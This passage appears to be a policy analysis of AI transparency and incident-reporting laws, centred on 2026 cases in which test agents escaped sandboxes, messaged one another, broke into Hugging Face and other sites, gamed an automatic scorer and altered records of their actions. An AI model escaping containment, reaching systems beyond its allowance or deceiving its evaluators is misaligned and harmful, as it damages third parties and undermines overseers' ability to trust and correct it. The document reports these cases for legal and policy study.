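Google scores higher than OpenAI in the first column and much lower in the second, because the Transparency Index gives credit for publishing facts about a model and SaferAI gives credit for firm commitments. A lawmaker who wanted to require "transparency" would have to decide which of these to ask for.

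### After publication became law

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, between two editions of the AI Safety Index, which allows a rough comparison. Among the five American developers in the table above that had to publish a framework or already did, Meta's overall grade rose from D to D+, OpenAI's fell from C+ to C, xAI's fell from D to F, and Anthropic's and Google's stayed the same. The grades don't show a general improvement, and the changes may have nothing to do with the law, because the institute also added indicators on safety incidents and military use between editions.

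The frameworks became more complete. The institute observed that all five companies had published or updated theirs as American and European deadlines approached, though some frameworks still lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Redactions are harder to assess because neither the Transparency Index nor the AI Safety Index has an indicator for them. The scores therefore don't show how freely companies have used SB 53's grounds for redaction.

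By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped some of their most important promises, which were to pause unilaterally if a model came close to certain danger thresholds. Some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. A conditional promise still has some value, since the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model also hold back only if their rivals do, but reviewers for the index worried that all the companies would weaken their commitments together.

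Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted the retreat as a voluntary system eroding before governments had a durable replacement. California already had a replacement in force, but it doesn't stop a company from weakening a pledge.

Companies have also kept their most ambitious promises out of the documents the law requires. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. OpenAI did much the same in May 2026, according to the website TensorFeed. Stelling and colleagues graded Anthropic's voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive than the compliance framework. Anthropic softened its pause pledge in February 2026 by revising the voluntary policy.

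The split is defensible because lawyers will limit an enforceable document to what the company is certain it can do, while a separate policy leaves engineers free to aim higher. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk should still apply to both. But the document that California can enforce as a promise may be the less demanding one, which is roughly what one would expect from Edelman's account of employers and civil rights law.

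### Changes that companies did not announce

*Silent Revision* (Louis Yiven Zhu, 2026) tested how much AI developers leave out when they explain revisions to their frameworks. Zhu collected every retrievable public version of 12 developers' frameworks, along with the changelog or announcement for each revision, and tracked 710 individual commitments from one version to the next. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, a threshold, the strength of an obligation or what happens when a model fails a test.

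About 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Companies did not describe 64% of material changes clearly enough for a reader to learn what had changed and in which direction. If mentioning the general subject counts as disclosure, the figure falls to 30%. By the stricter standard, companies failed to disclose 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings, so someone who reads only the announcements will think the frameworks are holding up better than they are.

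These numbers have limitations. Splitting one promise into three can raise the share of unannounced changes, because announcements tend to describe changes in groups. A Claude model from Anthropic, one of the companies in the study, did the first round of coding. Zhu then reviewed about a third of the cases individually, and no other person coded them independently. The totals also pool revisions from different years, so on their own they can't show whether SB 53 made companies more candid.

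SB 53 requires a company to justify a material change, but the company can give general reasons for a revision without listing what it revised. Zhu proposed that companies also publish a redline, which marks every textual difference between two versions and takes little effort to produce. Anthropic has published one for each recent revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Zhu traced one of these revisions in full and found five material changes among 61 commitments. The redline marked all five, while a reader relying only on Anthropic's written summaries would have missed two of them on the strict count.

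Anthropic's changelog for its legally required framework describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but the company has removed the three earlier texts from the portal where it published them. Readers can't check the changelog unless they saved those texts. Across the industry, Zhu found nine cases in which a company had replaced a file with a changed text under the same address or version number. xAI did not publicly describe the changes in any of its four revisions. A legislature could fix most of these problems by requiring companies to keep old versions online and publish a redline with each new one.

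### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

Five weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first it had classed as "high" risk for cybersecurity. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for such models, meant to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

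OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the safeguards were necessary only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. GPT-5.3-Codex, it said, had not shown this ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the system card. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, answered that the wording didn't look ambiguous.

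OpenAI's defense also depends on a judgment that outsiders can't check. The company admitted that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and the opinion of its own experts. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global rankings for completing tasks autonomously. In the introduction to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI advertises that the model can "take on long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". A long task under a user's supervision differs from long-range autonomy, but a reader could fairly ask how OpenAI distinguishes the two.

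The stronger complaint is about timing, because a company that explains a promise in the same document that announces the product can interpret its own rule after it knows the test results. If the framework was unclear, OpenAI could have published a dated new version before the release and explained the change.

California's attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, had predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, tips from insiders and the attorney general's own suspicions. The complaint against OpenAI did come from outside the government.

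Still, the Midas Project could make its case within days because OpenAI had published both a specific rule and a result. That gives every developer a reason to make its next framework vaguer.

### Brief statements about training data

California's AB 2013, which also took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post information about their training data. xAI has challenged the law in court. Companies had disclosed little about this data before then. In the 2025 Transparency Index, they earned only 15% of the points for describing basic properties of their data, such as its size and languages, and only IBM named the sources it had licensed.

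The law lists a dozen items to cover, including the sources or owners of the datasets and whether they contain copyrighted or personal information. But it requires only a "high-level summary" and accepts general ranges for the amount of data. Companies responded with brief statements. A few paragraphs about broad categories of data may well satisfy the law without showing an author whether a particular book is in the collection. The EU's template at least requires the names of the most-used websites, so a reader can see when a company has left them out.

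### Hiring software in New York City

The clearest test of whether disclosure becomes box-ticking is an older law on a different kind of AI, New York City's Local Law 144. Enacted in 2021 and in force since 2023, it covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. Employers that use such software must commission an independent audit for race and sex bias every year, post a summary of the results and notify applicants.

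For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for these documents on the websites of 391 employers. The students found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13, less than 5% in each case, but nobody could tell how many of the others had broken the law. The law applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and the city's rules interpret that narrowly. An employer that decides its recruiters still have the main say can conclude that the law doesn't cover its software, without having to publish or explain that conclusion.

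The students' results illustrate the problem Dye described with silent companies. Employers with no such software, employers with a plausible exemption and employers breaking the law all look the same from outside. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, meaning the software selected each group at no less than four-fifths of the rate of the most favored group. US regulators commonly treat a ratio below that as a warning sign of discrimination. The software may have been fair, but employers that received bad results could also have stopped using the product or decided that the law did not apply, and never published their audits.

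Even a posted audit can be hard to interpret. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and what that evidence means. Employers may leave some historical data out of the audit if they disclose the omission. The law also sets no passing mark, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the software.

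Enforcement did not make up for these gaps. In December 2025, New York State's comptroller reported that the city department responsible for the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints, which works poorly for this law because applicants who never receive a notice have no way of knowing that software was used in the decision.

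This kind of silence is less of a problem under SB 53. Only a handful of companies train the largest models, so people would notice if one of them had no framework. But a company doesn't have to tell anyone when it decides that a model update is too minor for a new report, or that a change to its framework isn't material.

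## Case reports: the AI agent break-ins of 2026

Companies also judge for themselves whether an incident is serious enough to report. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The public probably knows more about this incident than about any other of its kind, but none of that information became public because of California's reporting law.

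### Who learned what, and when

OpenAI had given the agents hacking problems to measure their skill, and had switched off the filters that stop its public models from carrying out cyberattacks. It intended each agent to work alone, on a virtual computer cut off from the internet. Many of the problems turned out to be impossible. Agents that got stuck found ways to leave each other messages and to reach the internet, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

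The dates up to July 20 come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report.

| Date | Event | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training exchange messages and reach the internet | One team inside OpenAI |
| June 27 | A security alert leads to the agents' message board; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | OpenAI's responders |
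| July 5 | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service; it resumes testing two days later | OpenAI's security staff |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in | The public |
| July 19–20 | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents to the break-in | OpenAI, then Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public |
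| July 28 | OpenAI adds that the agents also used four accounts on other services | The public |
| August 5 | OpenAI staff tell a security conference that agents had been exchanging messages since May | The public |
| August 26 | OpenAI and outside reviewers publish their reports | The public |

The facts most useful for judging OpenAI's conduct came out last. Readers learned in July that a test had gone badly wrong, but they didn't learn until late August that staff had seen agents on the internet in May, or that responders had let a test continue in June after finding the message board. OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also said that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident had not understood the significance of the message board, and a reporting law can't make a company report a warning sign that its own incident managers have missed.

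Hugging Face, the victim, gave the first public notice in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company said that an autonomous system had attacked it, but it didn't know which model was behind the attack. By the time OpenAI realized that its own models were responsible, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then published within a day, but Hugging Face's notice had already prompted people to look for the culprit, so OpenAI had a good reason to come forward before someone else identified it.

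OpenAI was slower to disclose an incident that nobody had yet connected to it. In September, Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* reported that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks without disclosing it. Agents had made at least 15,000 edits to a small German wiki for programmers, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website*. OpenAI employees had repeatedly visited the site afterward, which was one clue that the company was involved. The National CIO Review's *OpenAI Agents Break Out of Testing and Hijack German Wiki* noted that OpenAI acknowledged the incident but denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. Within days, Fortune (2026) reported that independent researchers had found more websites where agents that seemed to be OpenAI's had acted without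 permission.

OpenAI may have considered the wiki incident minor, since vandalizing a hobby site is much less serious than breaking into a company's production systems. It also doesn't always wait for outsiders to expose an incident. The day before it admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, it disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to the software site GitHub, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Still, the German case shows that a company can publish a long and frank report on one incident while keeping quiet about another.

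### A review on OpenAI's terms

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported on the outside review by METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The three researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, after OpenAI invited them back twice, partly to give them more complete data. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

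In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had broken into Hugging Face to get the test solutions. But in their review, Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make cheating look legitimate. This is arguably more worrying than stealing answers, because an agent that learns to fool its examiner can make every later test result unreliable.

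The reviewers could say much less about OpenAI's own conduct. OpenAI limited the review to June 26 through July 13, which left out the activity in May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. Greenblatt (2026) explained in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, on Redwood's website, that the agreement also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how far the intrusion had spread. OpenAI could redact anything not already public, except the general terms of the review. The reviewers wrote that, except where they noted otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions.

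There was also too much material for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models that had taken part in the attack. They caught these agents making mistakes and could not rule out that the model had misled them on purpose.

### Applying the definition

This table applies SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident to the break-in, using the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an online copy of the statute:

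| Kind of incident | The facts in July | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a model's weights, or changing or stealing them, that results in death or bodily injury | No one suffered an injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that comes true | The agents carried out an unsupervised cyberattack and evaded control, both of which are on the law's list, but the damage was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion | No |
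| Loss of control that causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but no one suffered an injury | No |
| Deception of the developer to get around its controls or monitoring | The agents tried to disguise their cheating | Arguable |

The deception clause applies only to incidents that meet all of its conditions. Arnold and Llerena (2026) worked through those conditions in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* in July, when little information was public.

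First, the model must have used "deceptive techniques" against its developer to defeat the developer's controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought this uncertain because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide anything. The August review found that more than 7% of the transcripts contained small experiments in which an agent made it appear that it had run one command when it had run another. Agents also tried to alter records of their actions. But they were mostly trying to fool the automatic scorer, and Greenblatt wrote that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. OpenAI could argue that a scorer is neither a control nor a monitor, and the state could answer that the agents were falsifying the records a human investigator would need.

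Second, the deception must have happened outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Arnold and Llerena thought the break-in arguably met this condition. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not deception, so KQED read the exemption too broadly when it reported that the law expressly excludes this kind of test.

Third, the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest condition to meet. Most improvements in a model's abilities increase the damage it could do, and this incident caused limited financial loss. But OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for the world, so the company would find it awkward to argue that the risk had not increased.

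On August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. That was reasonable given what the public knew then, since no one had been hurt and the evidence of deception was thin. Better evidence came out 16 days later. The clause has a flaw that Arnold and Llerena had pointed out in July. A developer has to report an incident only if it can already tell that the incident involved deception and raised the risk of catastrophe, but officials need the report to help determine whether it did.

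The state would have learned little from a report, because SB 53 requires only a few basic facts. The state would also have kept the report confidential.

### Calls for a stronger law

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, told the same hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." The law had been in force for seven months. If the head of the responsible committee couldn't tell whether companies were obeying it, the public probably couldn't either. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services replied to critics that lawmakers had never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. That is fair, but this incident involved hundreds of agents that had escaped their developer's control.

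OpenAI asked for a stronger law later in August, after lobbying against SB 53 the year before. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted California to adopt stricter cybersecurity rules and require developers to monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents such as break-ins. Darren Kimura, who runs a company specializing in AI control systems, warned that such rules could become a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he accepted that the protections might also be necessary. OpenAI made a similar point in 2025, when it told the governor that early-stage companies often can't afford to comply. The legislature could avoid most of the problem by applying the new duties only to large developers, as it already does with frameworks.

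State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 strong. In September he told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident because the state would have had several ways to invoke it. He was running for Congress and had an interest in showing that his critics had been wrong. His claim is plausible because SB 1047's duties began before training, so they would have applied to a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

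It is less clear whether SB 1047 would have prevented the break-in. Nathan Calvin of Encode argued that its mandatory audits and other duties could have helped. An auditor might have asked why agents could use a shared service to exchange messages. But audits under SB 1047 would have taken place once a year, and at OpenAI two months passed between the first message and the attack on Hugging Face.

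### California's lawsuit

State officials could investigate without SB 53. In early August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the attack, as MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reported. Later that month, Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence, according to CyberScoop. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also investigated OpenAI and sued the company on November 16.

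In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, while assuring the public that it kept them under strict control. He also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet tested these allegations.

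The introduction to the complaint doesn't define a loss of control, so the figure of 80 could include both serious break-ins and agents that briefly opened a forbidden web page. Nobody can say whether 80 is high without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran, and other developers have not published comparable totals. If the figure is correct, though, outsiders probably know about only a small share of the incidents.

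Bonta also alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" his investigation. He claims it answered his subpoena mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages it had sent to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports OpenAI's response that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem. The company pointed to its technical report, the outside review and its notices to affected organizations. It also complained that the suit singled it out over a problem that "every major AI lab" had identified. The statement Boone quoted did not dispute the figure of 80 or explain what OpenAI had given the state.

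The two sides disagree about how OpenAI learned of its loss of control. In the complaint, Bonta writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of it from Hugging Face. In its own report, OpenAI says that it found out through an internal alert on July 19 and contacted Hugging Face the next day. Knowing which account is correct would show whether OpenAI's monitoring worked at all, and a court can demand the logs that would settle the question.

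The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that he is also seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. That is far below SB 53's $1 million maximum, but there could be many violations, and an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably cost it far more than the fines.

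### What other developers found when they looked

OpenAI's disclosure led other companies to check their own records. According to the Center for AI Safety, Anthropic found that several of its models had also hacked into companies from test environments that were supposed to be sealed, and Meta then found the same. As far as anyone can tell, these companies had not been hiding known break-ins. Like Dye's managers who have nothing to disclose, they had nothing to report, but in their case this was because they had not looked.

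Anthropic disclosed four such cases between July 30 and September 9. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company said it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had acted recklessly by discounting evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment in any of the four cases.

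On October 9, Anthropic disclosed smaller incidents that it had found in a wider search. In July, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little harm. But Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police could not have reported the incident themselves, because they had no way to tell from the message that it came from an AI company's test.

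Meta and Google also confirmed incidents, but more briefly. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during a test, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had disclosed that models had escaped containment, according to KQED. Two more followed within two months, roughly as the unraveling argument would predict once silence started to look suspicious. But the argument predicts only that companies will admit to having a problem, and they would still have little reason to publish every case.

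In mid-October the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, the first two companies to come forward, in an investigation of possible consumer protection violations that it had begun in the summer. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said it had sent similar demands to people at other AI companies. The agency relies on its general power over unfair or deceptive practices, so it can ask about an incident even if no one was hurt. It has not shown that either company broke the law.

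### Whether candor gets punished

Most of the detail about these incidents comes from voluntary disclosure, including thousands of agents' messages that no current law would have required OpenAI to give researchers. But OpenAI also chose which incidents and dates outsiders could examine. SB 53 produced no information, although OpenAI did report the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office. Members of Congress sent letters demanding records, "to little avail", according to Mission Local. California's investigation, backed by subpoenas, produced the count of more than 80 but, by Bonta's account, very little about the individual cases. Independent researchers traced the German case to OpenAI by studying what the agents had left on public websites, a method that works only when agents leave visible traces.

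Much depends on companies volunteering information, so it matters whether doing so hurts them. OpenAI's experience when it published its fullest report in August was discouraging. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with the warnings the company had missed. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, drew attention to what OpenAI still hadn't disclosed. Both stories were legitimate, but a company that had published less would have given reporters less to work with.

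Legal exposure gives companies another reason to stay silent. Suppose a company discovers an incident that nobody else knows about. Disclosing it would cost $10 million in lawsuits and lost business, while getting caught hiding it would cost $40 million. Silence is cheaper on average if the chance of getting caught is below 25%. If prosecutors start using companies' own reports against them and the cost of disclosure doubles, that threshold rises to 50%. If the cost of getting caught also doubles, the threshold returns to 25%.

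Bonta's lawsuit could either discourage or encourage disclosure. He cites OpenAI's own reports from October and November, which described agents disabling the systems that monitored them and more capable models becoming harder to supervise. A cautious lawyer at another company might advise against publishing such research. But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of withholding information, which makes an incomplete account riskier. OpenAI published those reports after he had announced his investigation, so the threat of a suit had not stopped it from disclosing such findings by then.

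There is more direct evidence that the fear of discouraging candor affected the outside review. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues wrote that they knew their findings might make developers less willing to invite outsiders in after future incidents, and that this concern influenced some of their judgment calls during drafting and redaction, although they stood by their conclusions. They deserve credit for admitting it. Investigators with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about this.

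## Compute figures, trade secrets and what rivals learn

Reporting training compute takes less judgment than deciding whether to report an incident, because compute is a single number that a developer already has to know to tell which laws apply to it. Governments want the figure because it is an easy way to find the few models that most need scrutiny. Developers often keep it secret because a competent engineer can use it to work out several other facts.

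### How one number gives away another

A rule of thumb for language models is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights, which makes six. Alder, the invented model from Lyon, has 320 billion parameters and trained on 18 trillion tokens:

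6 × 320 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

Any two of these numbers give the third. If the company published only Alder's parameters and compute, a rival could divide 3.5 × 10^25 by 6 × 320 billion and get about 18 trillion tokens. The rule also works on real models. In 2024 Meta published all three numbers for the largest version of Llama 3.1: 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens and 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The rule gives 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP from the first two.

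Hardware records lead to the same answer. Training Alder took 24 million chip-hours. Suppose each chip managed 400 trillion operations per second in practice, about 40% of the advertised peak for Nvidia's H100:

24 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 400 trillion ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

An electricity figure gives the chip-hours. If each chip used 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, Alder's 31,000 megawatt-hours would come to about 24 million chip-hours. (The EU's form rounds Alder's compute for national authorities but not its energy use, so an official who knew the type of chip could largely undo the rounding.)

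A rival could also estimate the cost, which would be $48 million at $2 per chip-hour. If Alder performed as well as the rival's own model on a third of the compute, the rival would know that a better method existed, though not what it was.

The figure doesn't show whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, how well its safeguards work or how good its training data were. It also leaves out the compute a model uses when it spends longer on an answer. The rule for estimating compute can mislead when a model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so using the total would overestimate its compute by a factor of about 18. Compute is therefore useful for choosing which models to test, but it can't replace the tests.

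### Washington's short-lived reporting duty

The federal government once collected this information. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defense. Companies training or planning to train a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how they protected the weights and the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and computing power.

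In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. Companies would have disclosed any training run or cluster they planned for the next six months that exceeded the thresholds, then answered the bureau's follow-up questions. The bureau expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies. It would have kept the reports confidential, so rivals would have learned little from them unless someone leaked or stole them.

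President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, ending the reporting duty before the bureau had finished the rule. A month later xAI released Grok-3, which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates was the first model above the duty's threshold of 10^26 operations. Epoch AI projects that about 30 models will exceed that threshold by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

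No American law now requires a developer to state how much compute it used to train a model. The three state laws use the 10^26 threshold, but readers of a company's SB 53 framework can infer only that the company has probably started training at least one model above it. New York's new office could use its rule-making power to ask for each model's training compute.

Few leading developers volunteer their training compute, as the Transparency Index showed, so Epoch AI estimates it from public information and grades each estimate for precision. Epoch based its estimate for Pangu Ultra, from the Chinese company Huawei, on the number of parameters and the size of the dataset, and its estimate for Grok-2 on training time, hardware and statements by xAI and Elon Musk. It rates both estimates as high-precision. Epoch had to infer the compute for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro from benchmark scores, and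 it rates that figure as low-precision, along with those for OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. It could only speculate that GPT-4.1 used more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

Outsiders can therefore estimate a company's compute reasonably well only when it talks about its hardware, so a mandate would add the most information about companies that don't.

### xAI's suit over training data

California's AB 2013 comes closer than any other American law to requiring a compute figure. It requires developers to disclose 12 items about their training data, including the approximate number of data points. If a model's parameter count were public and the data points were tokens, readers could roughly estimate its training compute from the two numbers.

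xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued California's attorney general on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. It published a brief statement about its data the next day as a precaution. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company asked a federal court to suspend enforcement while the case continued. Judge Jesus Bernal let the suit proceed but refused to suspend enforcement on March 4, 2026.

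The first claim rested on the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it. Courts treat trade secrets as property, and xAI said the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods of cleaning them, were trade secrets. It gave the example of a developer that trains a legal model on briefs its competitors haven't collected. If competitors learned the source, they could get the same briefs and the developer would lose its advantage. xAI also argued that it began investing in its data in 2023, before legislators introduced the bill, and had no reason to expect to lose its secrets. That argument is weaker for Grok-3 and Grok-4, which xAI released after the governor signed the law.

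The judge accepted that information about datasets could be a trade secret but found that xAI had not shown its own qualified. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), the company had conceded that many developers' datasets overlap. It had not alleged that its datasets were unique or much larger than its competitors', or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quoted the judge criticizing xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". A company can't easily describe a secret in a public filing, but courts often let litigants submit the details under seal. xAI had cited court orders protecting training data in other AI lawsuits.

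xAI's second claim was about free speech. It argued that the First Amendment protects the right not to state facts as well as opinions, and that the law discriminates by viewpoint because it exempts models used solely for security, aircraft operations or national defense. The judge found that the law probably regulates commercial speech, which gets less protection, because the disclosures inform people about a product they may use. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, quotes the example of a customer who wants to know whether a model was trained on medical data.

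This was xAI's best claim. The judge saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on it, but blocking enforcement early requires that a win be likely. California may still have to show that the summaries help consumers and that the law requires no more than necessary.

xAI's third claim was that the law is too vague to obey, since it doesn't define "dataset" or indicate whether a "high-level summary" means 100 words or 100 pages. The judge noted that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint with no apparent difficulty, and found that the list of 12 topics probably gave companies enough guidance.

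xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. It pressed the court on November 18 to reverse the ruling, and the court had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. The law remains in force in the meantime. Whatever the appeals court decides about the early request, the judge has not made a final ruling on any of the three claims.

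### When courts accept compelled facts

The appeal matters beyond training data because the court may decide how strong a reason a state needs for making AI companies disclose information. American courts mainly use three tests for such laws, two of them named after Supreme Court cases:

| Test | When it usually applies | What the law must do |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial statements about a product or service | Serve a legitimate purpose, such as preventing deception, without an undue burden |
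| *Central Hudson* | Other commercial speech | Directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | Compelled opinions on political or ideological subjects, and most other compelled speech that isn't commercial | Serve a compelling interest by narrowly tailored means |

Few laws survive strict scrutiny, and California's AB 587 probably would not have. It required social media companies to report twice a year on how they defined and handled hate speech, disinformation and other categories of content. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, Judge Milan Smith (2024) wrote for a Ninth Circuit panel that sided with Musk's social media company. The panel reasoned that the reports were not commercial speech because they made companies take positions on controversial questions about speech. It suggested that a state might instead ask whether a company moderates a category,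 without requiring a definition. In *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*, the law professor Eric Goldman doubted that this was a real alternative, since the court acknowledged that such a law might be unconstitutional too.

The same court upheld an Oregon law that required drug companies to explain large price increases. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*, Judge Lucy Koh (2025) reasoned that information about the cost and price of a particular drug is commercial speech, even when a company would rather not disclose it. The law passed the *Central Hudson* test. Koh also favored more lenient review of reports that companies file with a government agency, unless the agency demands political or ideological opinions, but the court did not need to decide that question.

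A duty to report training compute would probably be safe under this reasoning, because the number is a plain fact about a product. A duty to produce a frontier AI framework is more open to legal challenge, because it requires a company's judgment about danger. In another 2024 case, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a law that made online businesses assess whether their services might harm children, even though the reports were confidential. A developer could argue that assessing catastrophic risk is similar. California could answer that developers are describing physical dangers from their own products, in their own words, while *NetChoice* was about harm from other people's speech. California seems to have the better argument, but no appeals court has ruled on it.

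Oregon's experience also shows that companies claim secrecy freely when they have little to lose by it. Drug manufacturers had made 4,865 trade-secret claims in 1,112 reports by May 2020, and more than 10,500 by December 2023. The state has never published any of the information they claimed was secret. Koh rejected the manufacturers' argument that publication would always be an unconstitutional taking, reasoning that the effect would depend on the secret and how much of it the state revealed.

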